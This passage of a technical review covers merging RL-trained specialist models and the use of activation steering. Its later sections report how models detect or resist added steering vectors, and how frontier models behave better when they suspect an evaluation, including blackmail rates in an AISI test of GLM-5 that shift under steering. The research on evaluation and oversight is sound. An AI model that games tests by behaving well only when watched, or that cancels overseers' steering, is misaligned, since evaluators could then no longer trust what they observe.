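The best joint policy goes right and earns 1.2 at C. Both specialists go left, so averaging their action probabilities never takes the agent to C. Adding their value functions doesn't help either, because the sum of 2 for going left counts both a later turn to A and a later turn to B, and the agent can make only one.

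### Reusing old value functions

The rule for a fixed policy is still useful. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features φ, chosen so that the reward is a weighted sum, r = φ·w. For each old policy π, the agent learns the successor features ψ^π(s, a). These are the amounts of each feature it can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on, with later amounts discounted by a factor γ per step. The value of the old policy on a new task is then

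Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w,

so a new task requires only new weights w. In the example, the features are the payments under the two goals, and the joint task has w = (1, 1).

To choose an action, the agent evaluates every old policy in this way and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^πᵢ(s, a).

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that the new policy is at least as good as the best old one from any starting point, provided the values are exact. If the values are wrong by up to ε, the new policy can fall short by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

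At the fork, this method finds C, but only because of the one-way doors. Once through the right-hand door, even the goal-one specialist has to end up at C, so going right has a value of 1.2. Without the doors, that specialist would walk back to A. Going right would then be worth slightly less than going left, so the agent would go left and get 1. The method evaluates one new move followed by an old policy, so it can miss improvements that take several new moves in a row.

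Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss compared with the best possible policy. With exact values, the loss is at most 2φ_max·d/(1 − γ), where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list and d is the distance from w to the nearest task the agent has already solved. In the example, with γ = 0.99, that limit is 200, although no site gives a reward above 1.2. The guarantee is useful only if the agent has already solved a very similar task. The experimental results were more encouraging. In a simulated building where the rewards for picking up objects kept changing, the method collected more than twice as much reward as an earlier way of reusing policies. A simulated robot arm that trained on four of twelve targets also got better at reaching the other eight.

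### Averaging policies that keep some randomness

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) used agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random. The best policy for such an agent gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α is the weight of the bonus. Averaging the Q-functions of two specialists with policies π₁ and π₂ therefore gives a policy proportional to √(π₁π₂), which can be computed from the specialists' action probabilities alone.

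If Q̄ is the average of the specialists' Q-functions and Q* is the best Q-function for the average of their rewards, then with α = 1

Q̄ ≥ Q* ≥ Q̄ − C.

C adds up the specialists' disagreement over future steps, along the path where they disagree most. The disagreement at each step is −2 log Σ √(π₁(a)π₂(a)), summed over the actions a. At the fork between A and B, this is 0.24 if each specialist takes its own side with a probability of 73%, 3.2 if the probability is 99%, and infinite if each always takes its own side. By this reasoning, confident specialists are the hardest to combine. Language models may therefore be hard to combine late in reinforcement learning, when their answers can lose nearly all their variety.

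The bound is a worst case, though. In a simulated task, Haarnoja and colleagues trained some policies to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and others to push it to a given vertical one. They then combined these policies to move the cylinder to specific points on the table. Even with DDPG, which produces deterministic policies, the combined policies left the cylinder slightly closer to the target than directly trained ones did in all three cases.

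They also trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it in all ten attempts but still stacked the blocks in three. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten attempts. The two policies were fairly easy to combine because the avoidance policy had also earned reward for moving towards the target block, so both must have called for similar movements for much of the way.

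### When the combination is exact

In Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, the proof of exact combination covers a class of control problems in which the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow, becomes linear. Solutions of linear equations add. van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning for tasks in which actions have certain results and the rewards differ only at the states that end the episode. If the new task is to reach either of two goals, the best value function is a smoothed maximum of the old ones,

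Q = τ log(w₁e^(Q₁/τ) + w₂e^(Q₂/τ)),

where τ is the weight of the randomness bonus and the w's add up to 1. As τ shrinks to zero, this becomes the plain maximum. An agent at the fork that has to satisfy either goal can compare 1 with 0.6 and correctly go left.

Satisfying both goals is harder, because an ordinary value function covers only the best site for its own goal. The goal-one specialist's value for going left is based only on A. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) therefore train extended value functions with a separate entry for every possible endpoint. "Or" takes the larger of two entries, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts the entry from the sum of its highest and lowest possible values. Under "and", A and B both get 0 and C gets 0.6, so the agent goes to C. This works because each entry concerns a single endpoint,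 and the best route to an endpoint is the same for every task.

The proof needs the same conditions as van Niekerk and colleagues' result, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues report optimal or near-optimal policies in experiments that violated those conditions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) show in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that two extended value functions are enough when each endpoint is either wanted or unwanted. One function treats every endpoint as wanted and the other treats none as wanted. For each endpoint, the agent uses the entry from the first function if the endpoint is wanted and from the second if it is not.

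They also give a counterexample showing that this fails when actions have random results. If an agent might slip on its way to A, its best route depends on whether the place where it would land also counts as a success. In the worst case, every set of wanted endpoints needs its own policy, so 20 endpoints would require more than a million policies.

A language model that answers a single question meets some of these conditions. Adding a token has a deterministic result, and in RLVR the reward usually comes at the end. But the model's endpoints are all the answers it could write, which is far too many to give each one its own entry. For an agent that uses software tools or talks to people, even the results of its actions aren't deterministic.

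### Merging weights, and why averaging can dilute them

Weight merging avoids value functions altogether. In task arithmetic, the developer adds up the task vectors of several specialists that started from the same model:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N).

Merging takes no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one specialist. The merge is a plain average when λ = 1/N. Adding the weight changes together may not combine the behaviours, so developers have to test whether it does.

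Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* that averaging suits supervised training better than reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning often leaves many weights almost unchanged. Suppose only one of three specialists changed a certain weight, by 0.03. Averaging reduces that change to 0.01, whereas if all three had changed it by 0.03, the average would still be 0.03. Adding the changes instead would preserve the single specialist's change but inflate the shared change to 0.09, so no single scaling factor λ is right for both.

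Yuan and colleagues examined three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for coding, tool use and long-context memory. Counting only changes larger than 0.00001, reinforcement learning had altered 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the memory agent's, so "sparse" describes only the coding agent's changes well. When they added only the changes unique to one agent to the original model, it improved at that agent's task and became hardly any worse at the other two. Shrinking those changes to a third of their size removed much of the gain.

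The merging method, RAM, averages the changes to a weight if at least two agents changed it and keeps the change at full size if only one did. A variant, RAM+, also enlarges changes made by only one agent by up to 20%, to compensate for how much averaging shrinks the shared ones. The table shows the average of the four tests in each field. DARE, an earlier method used here with task arithmetic, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest.

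| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| Coding agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Tool agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 57.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| DARE | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.5 |

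RAM+ beat each specialist in its own field. The pattern also fits the dilution explanation. RAM's advantage over task arithmetic is large in tool use and absent in coding, where the agent had few unique changes to dilute. Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes, or about 0.2% of all the weights, were unique to it.

Several details make the win over the specialists less impressive. The memory agent was as good at coding as the coding agent, so the three had partly learned the same things, and merging them may mostly reinforce an improvement they share. Some tests are also very small. On one tool-use test, RAM+ scored 70.8% and the tool agent 58.3%, but every score on that test is a multiple of 1/24, so the gap is probably three questions. The strength used for RAM+ was also the best of five on these same tests, although all five beat DARE.

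### Merging compared with joint training

People usually merge models because nobody has trained one model on all the tasks together, so there is rarely a joint model to compare with. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated apps and hidden checks grade the result. Starting from Qwen3-8B, McClendon trained one specialist on the easiest tasks, another on tasks of medium difficulty, and a joint model on both sets. McClendon then merged the specialists with RAM+ and with TIES. TIES discards small weight changes and, where the specialists changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps the stronger side.

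| Model | Tasks completed, out of 168 | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11 | not reported |
| Easy-task specialist | 21 | 0.379 |
| Medium-task specialist | 23 | 0.523 |
| Joint model | 27 | 0.539 |
| TIES merge | 24 | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 0.459 |

The merges and the joint model are statistically indistinguishable in the number of tasks they completed, but the test could only have detected a large difference. The joint model completed 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and the merge completed 13 that the joint model failed. For a significant result, these 27 tasks would have had to split at least 20 to 7, a gap of almost eight percentage points in completion rate. McClendon therefore claims only that there is no detectable difference, and notes that each model comes from a single training run.

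The merges compare less favourably on the share of checks passed, where both score significantly below the joint model. McClendon warns against making much of this. The merges completed slightly more tasks than the medium-task specialist but passed a smaller share of the checks, so the ranking depends on the measure. But the share of checks passed is the reward these models trained on, so a clear shortfall there deserves more weight than McClendon gives it if the question is whether merging can replace joint reinforcement learning.

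The experiment also roughly tests whether joint training finds behaviour that both specialists miss, like going to site C. It showed no sign of this. Choosing the better specialist for each task in hindsight would give an average score of 0.581, compared with 0.539 for the joint model. However, the two sets of tasks differed only in difficulty, and tasks with conflicting goals would be a better test.

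### Overlap that came from the training method

RAM+ did no better than TIES in this experiment, and the geometry of the task vectors helps to explain why. The two specialists had changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 65%. McClendon traces this to LoRA, which builds the change to each weight matrix by multiplying two small matrices:

ΔW = (α/r)BA.

Even if B and A contain few numbers, their product generally changes every weight in the matrix. Two specialists with adapters on the same matrices will therefore change mostly the same weights, whatever they learn. Yuan and colleagues developed RAM for agents whose training could change each weight separately, so the overlap between the weights they changed is more informative.

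The directions of the changes, however, were nearly unrelated. The cosine between the two task vectors was only 0.06 to 0.10, and where both specialists had changed a weight, they had changed it in the same direction 51.9% of the time, about as often as chance. To check that LoRA hadn't also produced this result, McClendon compared random adapters of the same shape with each other, which gave a cosine below 0.0001, and two stages of the same training run, which gave about 0.8. The small similarity between the specialists was therefore real, and it grew during training.

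If two task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, averaging them leaves each at half strength, as averaging two steering vectors does. RAM treats the overlapping weights as shared knowledge and averages them, so it dilutes the knowledge it was designed to protect. The merged models still completed about as many tasks as the joint model, which suggests that half strength was often enough. Cai and colleagues' scaled updates also worked best at less than full strength.

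### Preparing specialists before the merge

In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) change the specialists before merging them. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning puts no limit on what a specialist does with inputs from other tasks. In one experiment, an image classifier read photographed house numbers with 97.6% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 41.0% after they added the task vectors of seven classifiers trained for other subjects.

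Their remedy is to train each specialist briefly again, to teach it to give the same output probabilities as before on inputs from its own task and the same ones as the original model on inputs from the other tasks. This training needs inputs from every task but no correct answers. After the other seven classifiers had been trained this way, adding their task vectors left the house-number classifier at 94.9%.

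The benefit for language models depended on the merging method. Ramesh and colleagues merged five Llama-3.1-8B specialists, for instruction following, coding, maths, safety and multilingual reasoning. The specialists, each on its own test, averaged 66.5. Task arithmetic scored 65.1 without the preparation and 66.9 with it. The preparation raised AdaMerging, which tunes the merging coefficients on unlabelled inputs, from 58.4 to 68.9. Most of that gain came from instruction following, which recovered from 18.1 to 60.1. On Gemma-2-9B, the best merge improved only from 71.3 to 72.1.

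A merged model can score higher on average than the specialists and still lose some of their abilities. After the preparation, the AdaMerging model succeeded on 78.7% of the instruction-following prompts that the specialist had handled correctly, compared with 25.7% before. The extra training in the main experiments used the test inputs without their answers, although inputs from separate data worked almost as well for image classifiers. Ramesh and colleagues describe the specialists only as fine-tuned, so it remains to be shown that the preparation works as well after reinforcement learning.

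### Merge, distil or retrain

Ramesh and colleagues measure the interference in a merged model by how far its output probabilities differ from each specialist's on that specialist's own task:

(1/N) Σᵢ E[D(f(x; θᵢ), f(x; θ_merged))],

where D is a measure of difference, f gives the output probabilities and each average runs over the inputs x of task i. A developer can also train a single model to make this quantity as small as possible. That is distillation of several specialists into one. It costs a full round of training, but it needs only the specialists and their prompts, without the environments and rewards that produced them. It also doesn't matter how the specialists' weights line up, since the student copies their outputs.

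Distillation has the same difficulty at the fork. If a request calls for two skills at once, one teacher shows the student how to go to A and the other shows it how to go to B, but neither shows it how to go to C, which would be better. Merging could produce the better behaviour only by luck. Joint reinforcement learning can discover it by trial and error if the training tasks include such requests.

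Yuan and colleagues consider joint training impractical for agents because a developer would have to run every task's environment and reward system in parallel. This is possible in principle but takes a lot of resources. *RLVE* trained single models on hundreds of environments at once, though these needed far fewer resources to run than a simulated computer. McClendon's joint model was feasible because both specialists used the same environment.

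At least one industrial team has used merging. Yuan and colleagues report that the developers of UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates graphical interfaces, trained specialists by reinforcement learning in separate environments and then combined them by simple interpolation of the weights. This shows that the method is in use, but not that it beats distillation or joint training. The language models in these merging experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether RAM would still work at 70 billion or more. A developer who has all the environments can also combine methods by using a merged model as the starting point for a shorter round of joint training.

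## Models that detect or correct an added vector

Merging replaces a model's weights, so no old weights remain to counteract the change. A steering vector passes through the model's original layers, which may weaken it. The model may also drift off topic, then read what it wrote and return to the question. Or it may detect the vector and change its behavior in response, which would matter most when researchers steer a model to test it.

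### Counterweights in later layers

When researchers disable part of a language model, other parts often make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. A network that repairs damage might also counteract steering. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of the repair is in place before the damage.

They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal that decides whether the model calls a statement true or false. They varied that signal and measured what each later component contributed to the verdict:

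E(λ) = a + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which always pulls against the signal and pulls less when the signal is weaker. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened the signal and then reversed it. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the signal and 13 had no reliable slope. They chose components that write words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the network.

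If steering meets the same counterweights, they cancel a fixed fraction of its effect. Suppose a vector would raise a score by 1 and the counterweights reduce that gain by 0.4. The operator can recover the loss by multiplying the coefficient by 1.67, though that uses up more of the steering window. A mechanism that pushed back until the score returned to normal would be a much bigger problem, because raising the coefficient wouldn't overcome it.

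*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found evidence of self-correction in a diffusion language model, which writes by refining a whole passage over many steps. The model has an internal estimate of how far the process has gone. When the researchers changed this estimate at layer 6, most of the change disappeared by the final layers, and only extreme values left a lasting difference. The estimate is probably easy to correct because later layers can recompute it from the half-finished text.

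Ordinary language models show less sign of this. Shih and colleagues added function vectors to a Llama and a Qwen model, then subtracted the same vector at a later layer. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the steering effect unless it was done late in the network. So the vector had survived many layers, but the effect depended on its surviving, and a model that learned to cancel such vectors would have plenty of layers in which to do it.

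*MoRFI* (2026) gives a weaker hint that models correct an added vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective steering was 1.9 to 3.9 times as large as the activation shift it was meant to undo. Self-repair could explain the excess, but so could how the researchers set their scale, and they did not measure self-repair directly.

### Going off course and coming back

Some models visibly correct themselves in their output. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday things while adding a vector for an unrelated subject at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability fairly well, apart from a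 stray reference to optics.

The researchers set each vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, then used a judge model to identify explicit restarts. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart.

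A recovery rate of 3.8% is a minor nuisance for an operator, although the judge could miss a model that drifted back to the subject without announcing it. The rate also doesn't establish that recovery grows with model size. Llama-3.3-70B differs from the others in training as well as size, and McKenzie and colleagues steered it at an earlier relative depth than the 8-billion-parameter Llama (41% of the way through, against 59%), which left more layers to correct the disturbance. They chose that layer partly because recovery was easier to interpret there.

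When the unsteered model was given the beginning of an off-topic answer to continue, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases and improved in about 95% of those. On comparable prompts, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even without a vector to detect, and adding the vector makes recovery harder.

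It is less clear what happens after the restart. Under continued steering, the model's text scored 8.7 with no help, 30.4 after an on-topic passage supplied by the researchers, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. McKenzie and colleagues infer that on-topic context explains only about half of the recovery. But they took the 54.5 from 447 episodes in which the model had already recovered, and the other two figures from fresh attempts, so some of the gap may come from selecting successes.

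Removing 26 specific internal features cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not lower it. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. An operator who combines a steering vector with such an instruction may be working against the vector.

The experiment used concrete subjects because models rarely recognise abstract steering as abnormal. A vector for caution would make an answer more cautious without making it look like a mistake, so the text might contain nothing to trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering for honesty and other safety-relevant properties as an open question.

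### Models trained to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it stood for. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. For five of the models, they also measured how often a vector could push the model into a particular wrong answer to a factual question. Results are given as percentages.

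| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Concept named after | Steered to the wrong answer, before | Steered to the wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
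| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

No model reported a vector on clean prompts in the main test. With 125 clean trials, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, and rates were 4% to 6% in a side experiment on Gemma 2 9B.

After fine-tuning to detect steering, all five models became easier to steer to the wrong answer. This is partly because strong steering made the original models produce nonsense, which doesn't count as the wrong answer, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning also cut Gemma 2 9B's score on a school maths test from 82.8% to 13.0%, and this was the model whose steerability rose most relative to its starting point. Given both effects, it would be rash to conclude that awareness itself makes a model more suggestible.

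Fonseca Rivera and Africa's analysis of Gemma suggests why a model can detect an added vector without resisting it. In the later layers, the disturbances from vectors for different concepts gradually turn towards one shared direction, which the model converts into a report that it has been steered. Nothing in that process subtracts the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would need its own training objective.

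The detectors were also rather specialised. They worked on vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those made by averaging differences between activations, and missed nearly all others, including random ones. In theory, a better detector could do more. If activations vary from prompt to prompt with covariance Σ, the signal available to the best detector is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

An added vector of length 5 is much easier to detect along a direction where activations normally vary by 1 than along one where they vary by 10. The vectors that reproduced the gains from reinforcement learning lie mostly in directions where activations vary little, so by this formula they should be unusually easy to detect, though nobody seems to have tried to detect them.

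### What models detect without such training

Models that haven't been trained to detect added vectors do so much less reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, added a vector for a word such as "dust", and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest models in the test, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A detection counted only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, so the model couldn't have inferred the vector from its own text. Neither model reported an injected thought in 100 trials without a vector.

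However, the models had been told what to look for, and an operator wouldn't normally tell a model that it was being steered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to recognise the concept in 2 of 50 answers.

Open models can also detect added vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B does this. The model detected about 38% of vectors with no false positives. By default, a group of features in late layers makes the model answer "No". An added vector activates many weak signals in the layers just after it, and these suppress the "No" features. Preventing the "No" features from responding to the vector cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

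Low detection rates in a model's answers can hide a stronger signal inside the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that a vector had been injected, even though its middle layers carried a clear sign of the injection. Adding to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives.

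A vector might also just make a model more likely to say "yes". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls this a flaw in yes-or-no tests, though Lindsey found no such effect when asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) avoids the problem by asking which of several sentences the researchers had disturbed, or which of two they had disturbed more. Across six Llama and Gemma models, the ability to tell appeared at 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally increased with size.

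Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. They added trials with no vector, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too, and couldn't tell them from trials with a vector even when "the prompt did it" was one of the possible answers. The models may only be detecting that something is odd.

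That is a good objection to the word "introspection", but it should do little to reassure an operator, because a model that behaves differently whenever something seems odd would also behave differently under steering. None of these experiments on untrained models tested whether detection helps a model resist steering, and results from trained models suggest that it does not necessarily help.

### Redundancy as a simpler explanation

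The larger Gemma 3 models in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* may have resisted false facts because they store facts more redundantly, not because they detected or corrected the added vector. Suppose one component in a small model adds 1 to the score of the true answer, and a vector reverses that contribution. The score falls from 1 to −1, and the model's answer changes. If five components in a larger model each add 1 and the vector reverses one contribution, the score falls only from 5 to 3, and the model still gives the true answer.

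For false facts, this seems to me the more economical account, since it needs no mechanism that responds to steering.

It can't explain why Llama-3.3-70B left the topic and then returned to it while the same vector was being added, although the model could still attend to the question in the prompt at every token.

Measuring the vector's trace in the later layers could distinguish the two accounts. If the model is redundant, the trace should persist through the last layer but be outweighed by the redundant copies, whereas if the model corrects the disturbance, the trace should shrink, as it did in *Subliminal Clocks*. None of the studies discussed here measured this across model sizes. The remedy also depends on which account is right, since steering at several layers might reach the redundant copies but would do less against a mechanism that cancels each added vector.

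### Does reinforcement learning strengthen either mechanism?

No study discussed here isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on recovery or on detection.

RLVR makes tokens such as "wait" and "but" steadily more likely, and models trained to reason often correct themselves partway through an answer. This is indirect evidence that a reasoning model might restart more often under steering, and so recover more often, than Llama-3.3-70B, which wasn't trained to reason. But more restarts wouldn't necessarily mean more recoveries. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

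The closest evidence on detection comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which tested OLMo-3.1-32B after successive training stages. After training on example answers, the model reported injected thoughts 11.5 percentage points less often with an added vector than without one. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, it reported them 9.8 points more often with a vector than without. In a smaller training run, randomly swapping the better and worse answers removed nearly all of the benefit of this training. Reinforcement learning came later, so it can't have first produced the ability, but it may have strengthened or weakened it.

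The steering-awareness experiment also includes a rough comparison between QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen 2.5 32B, which has the same number of layers. QwQ's detection rates were slightly lower both before and after the fine-tuning. This doesn't suggest that training for reasoning makes steering easier to detect, but the two models may differ in other ways, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa didn't test whether QwQ was harder to steer.

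## Steering tests on frontier models

Anthropic steers its largest models to find out how they behave when they don't suspect they are being tested. That suspicion is now very common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well in such a test may do so only because it noticed the test. A steering vector that removed the suspicion and changed nothing else would solve this problem.

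These experiments come closest to testing whether steering works on very large, heavily trained policies, but they are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how the model should behave when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

### How Anthropic suppresses evaluation awareness

Anthropic describes the experiments in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the company found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became steadily more aware of evaluations during post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict text. Sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, also became more active. Anthropic's researchers then steered against such features. They also made vectors from pairs of prompts, such as one presenting a scenario as fiction and one presenting it as real.

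Steering made Sonnet 4.5 mention evaluations less often, but the effect on its behavior was less clear. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that the unsteered model gave no misaligned responses in Anthropic's safety evaluations, but more than 80% of the time it said it was being evaluated. Different steering vectors gave contradictory results, so a tester's conclusion could depend on the choice of vector.

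For Claude Opus 4.6, the most informative vector came from the contrast between testing and conversation. According to the system card's summary, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, steering against this vector in automated audits led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", and the model also talked less about being evaluated. One would expect this if Opus 4.6 behaved better partly because it suspected a test.

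Outside testers usually can't run this experiment because it requires access to the model's activations. Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned evaluation so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further work. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals.

Testers without such access can still edit the model's written reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, describes such experiments. The edits clearly changed covert behaviour, but that behaviour did not depend entirely on what the reasoning said about evaluation. One possible explanation Hobbhahn gives is that the model still recognises that it is being evaluated after its remarks about this are deleted. Steering could in principle act on that recognition.

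### Two explanations for the same increase

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a share a of cases and misbehaves in a share m of the others, the tester observes misbehaviour at the rate

R = (1 − a)m.

A steering vector is supposed to lower a and leave m alone. The tester sees only R, plus whatever the model chooses to write about being tested. These invented figures show how misleading R can be:

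| | Suspects a test | Misbehaves when unsuspecting | Observed misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Vector removes suspicion only | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Vector makes the model more reckless only | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| Vector removes suspicion and makes the model more cautious | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |

The second and third rows give the same result for different reasons. In the last row, the tester would conclude that suspicion had made no difference, although it had hidden at least three-quarters of the misbehaviour.

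Anthropic has also steered along emotion vectors, which change m directly, and found that steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions. Making a model more cheerful therefore does not necessarily make it safer.

Splitting the transcripts by whether the model mentions a test helps separate a from m, but only if models usually mention their suspicions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave and found that most of them almost never mention suspecting a test. It also found that removing instructions to reflect on the situation from the system prompt eliminated awareness, even in capable models. Where that works, rewriting the test is less invasive than steering the model.

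### The bookshelf vectors

In *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model* (2026), AISI's model transparency team repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, an open model from Z.ai. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, about ten times as many as the largest models in the comparisons of model size. But it uses only 40 billion of them for each token, fewer than a 70-billion-parameter Llama uses.

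*UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, describes the effects of steering but gives few rates. The team used a scenario in which an AI agent could commit blackmail. Following Anthropic, they steered at all layers at once, and they checked that GLM-5 could still do mathematics and call software tools. They tried Anthropic's contrasts between evaluation and deployment, along with many control vectors made from sentences unrelated to either.

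One control, a steering vector made from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf", changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector made to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and GLM-5 often wrote that it was in an evaluation.

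General damage can't easily explain this. If the model had merely noticed that something was wrong with its activations, both signs should have made it more suspicious. Opposite effects are what a simple linear approximation predicts for any vector that isn't exactly perpendicular to whatever drives the behaviour. If g is the direction in activation space that raises the tendency to blackmail fastest, a small push changes that tendency by about

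α(g · v),

and reversing v reverses the change. The bookshelf vector may therefore contain a small component that matters, alongside a larger one about shelves that doesn't. Steering at every layer gives such a component many chances to act.

In some cases, though, making a vector stronger reversed the direction of the change, so the response wasn't proportional to the vector's strength. One vector also made GLM-5 mention evaluation less often, and misbehave less often in the transcripts that didn't mention evaluation. That resembles the last row of the table above, where two effects cancel.

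A tester therefore needs many control vectors. If the intended vector is no better than an unrelated one, it will still have a larger effect than a single control half the time, but it will have a larger effect than all of 19 controls only one time in 20. The controls should also come from pairs of ordinary sentences, because a random vector may not capture whatever such pairs have in common, as happened with a random direction in Shih and colleagues' test on a smaller Qwen model.

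The AISI team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations. This is reasonable, because the bookshelf result shows only that a change in blackmail behavior is weak evidence that the evaluation vectors suppressed awareness. The vectors may still have done so.

### What the model thinks the test is for

The team also tried two vectors meant to change how GLM-5 interpreted the test's purpose, for example as measuring capability instead of safety. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as vectors meant to hide the fact that it was a test.

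The kind of test a model suspects also matters in Qwen3-32B. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks about testing in the model's reasoning into two kinds. Sometimes the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes it thought the user was testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, a set of safety-related requests, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about following instructions, depending on how the researchers steered it.

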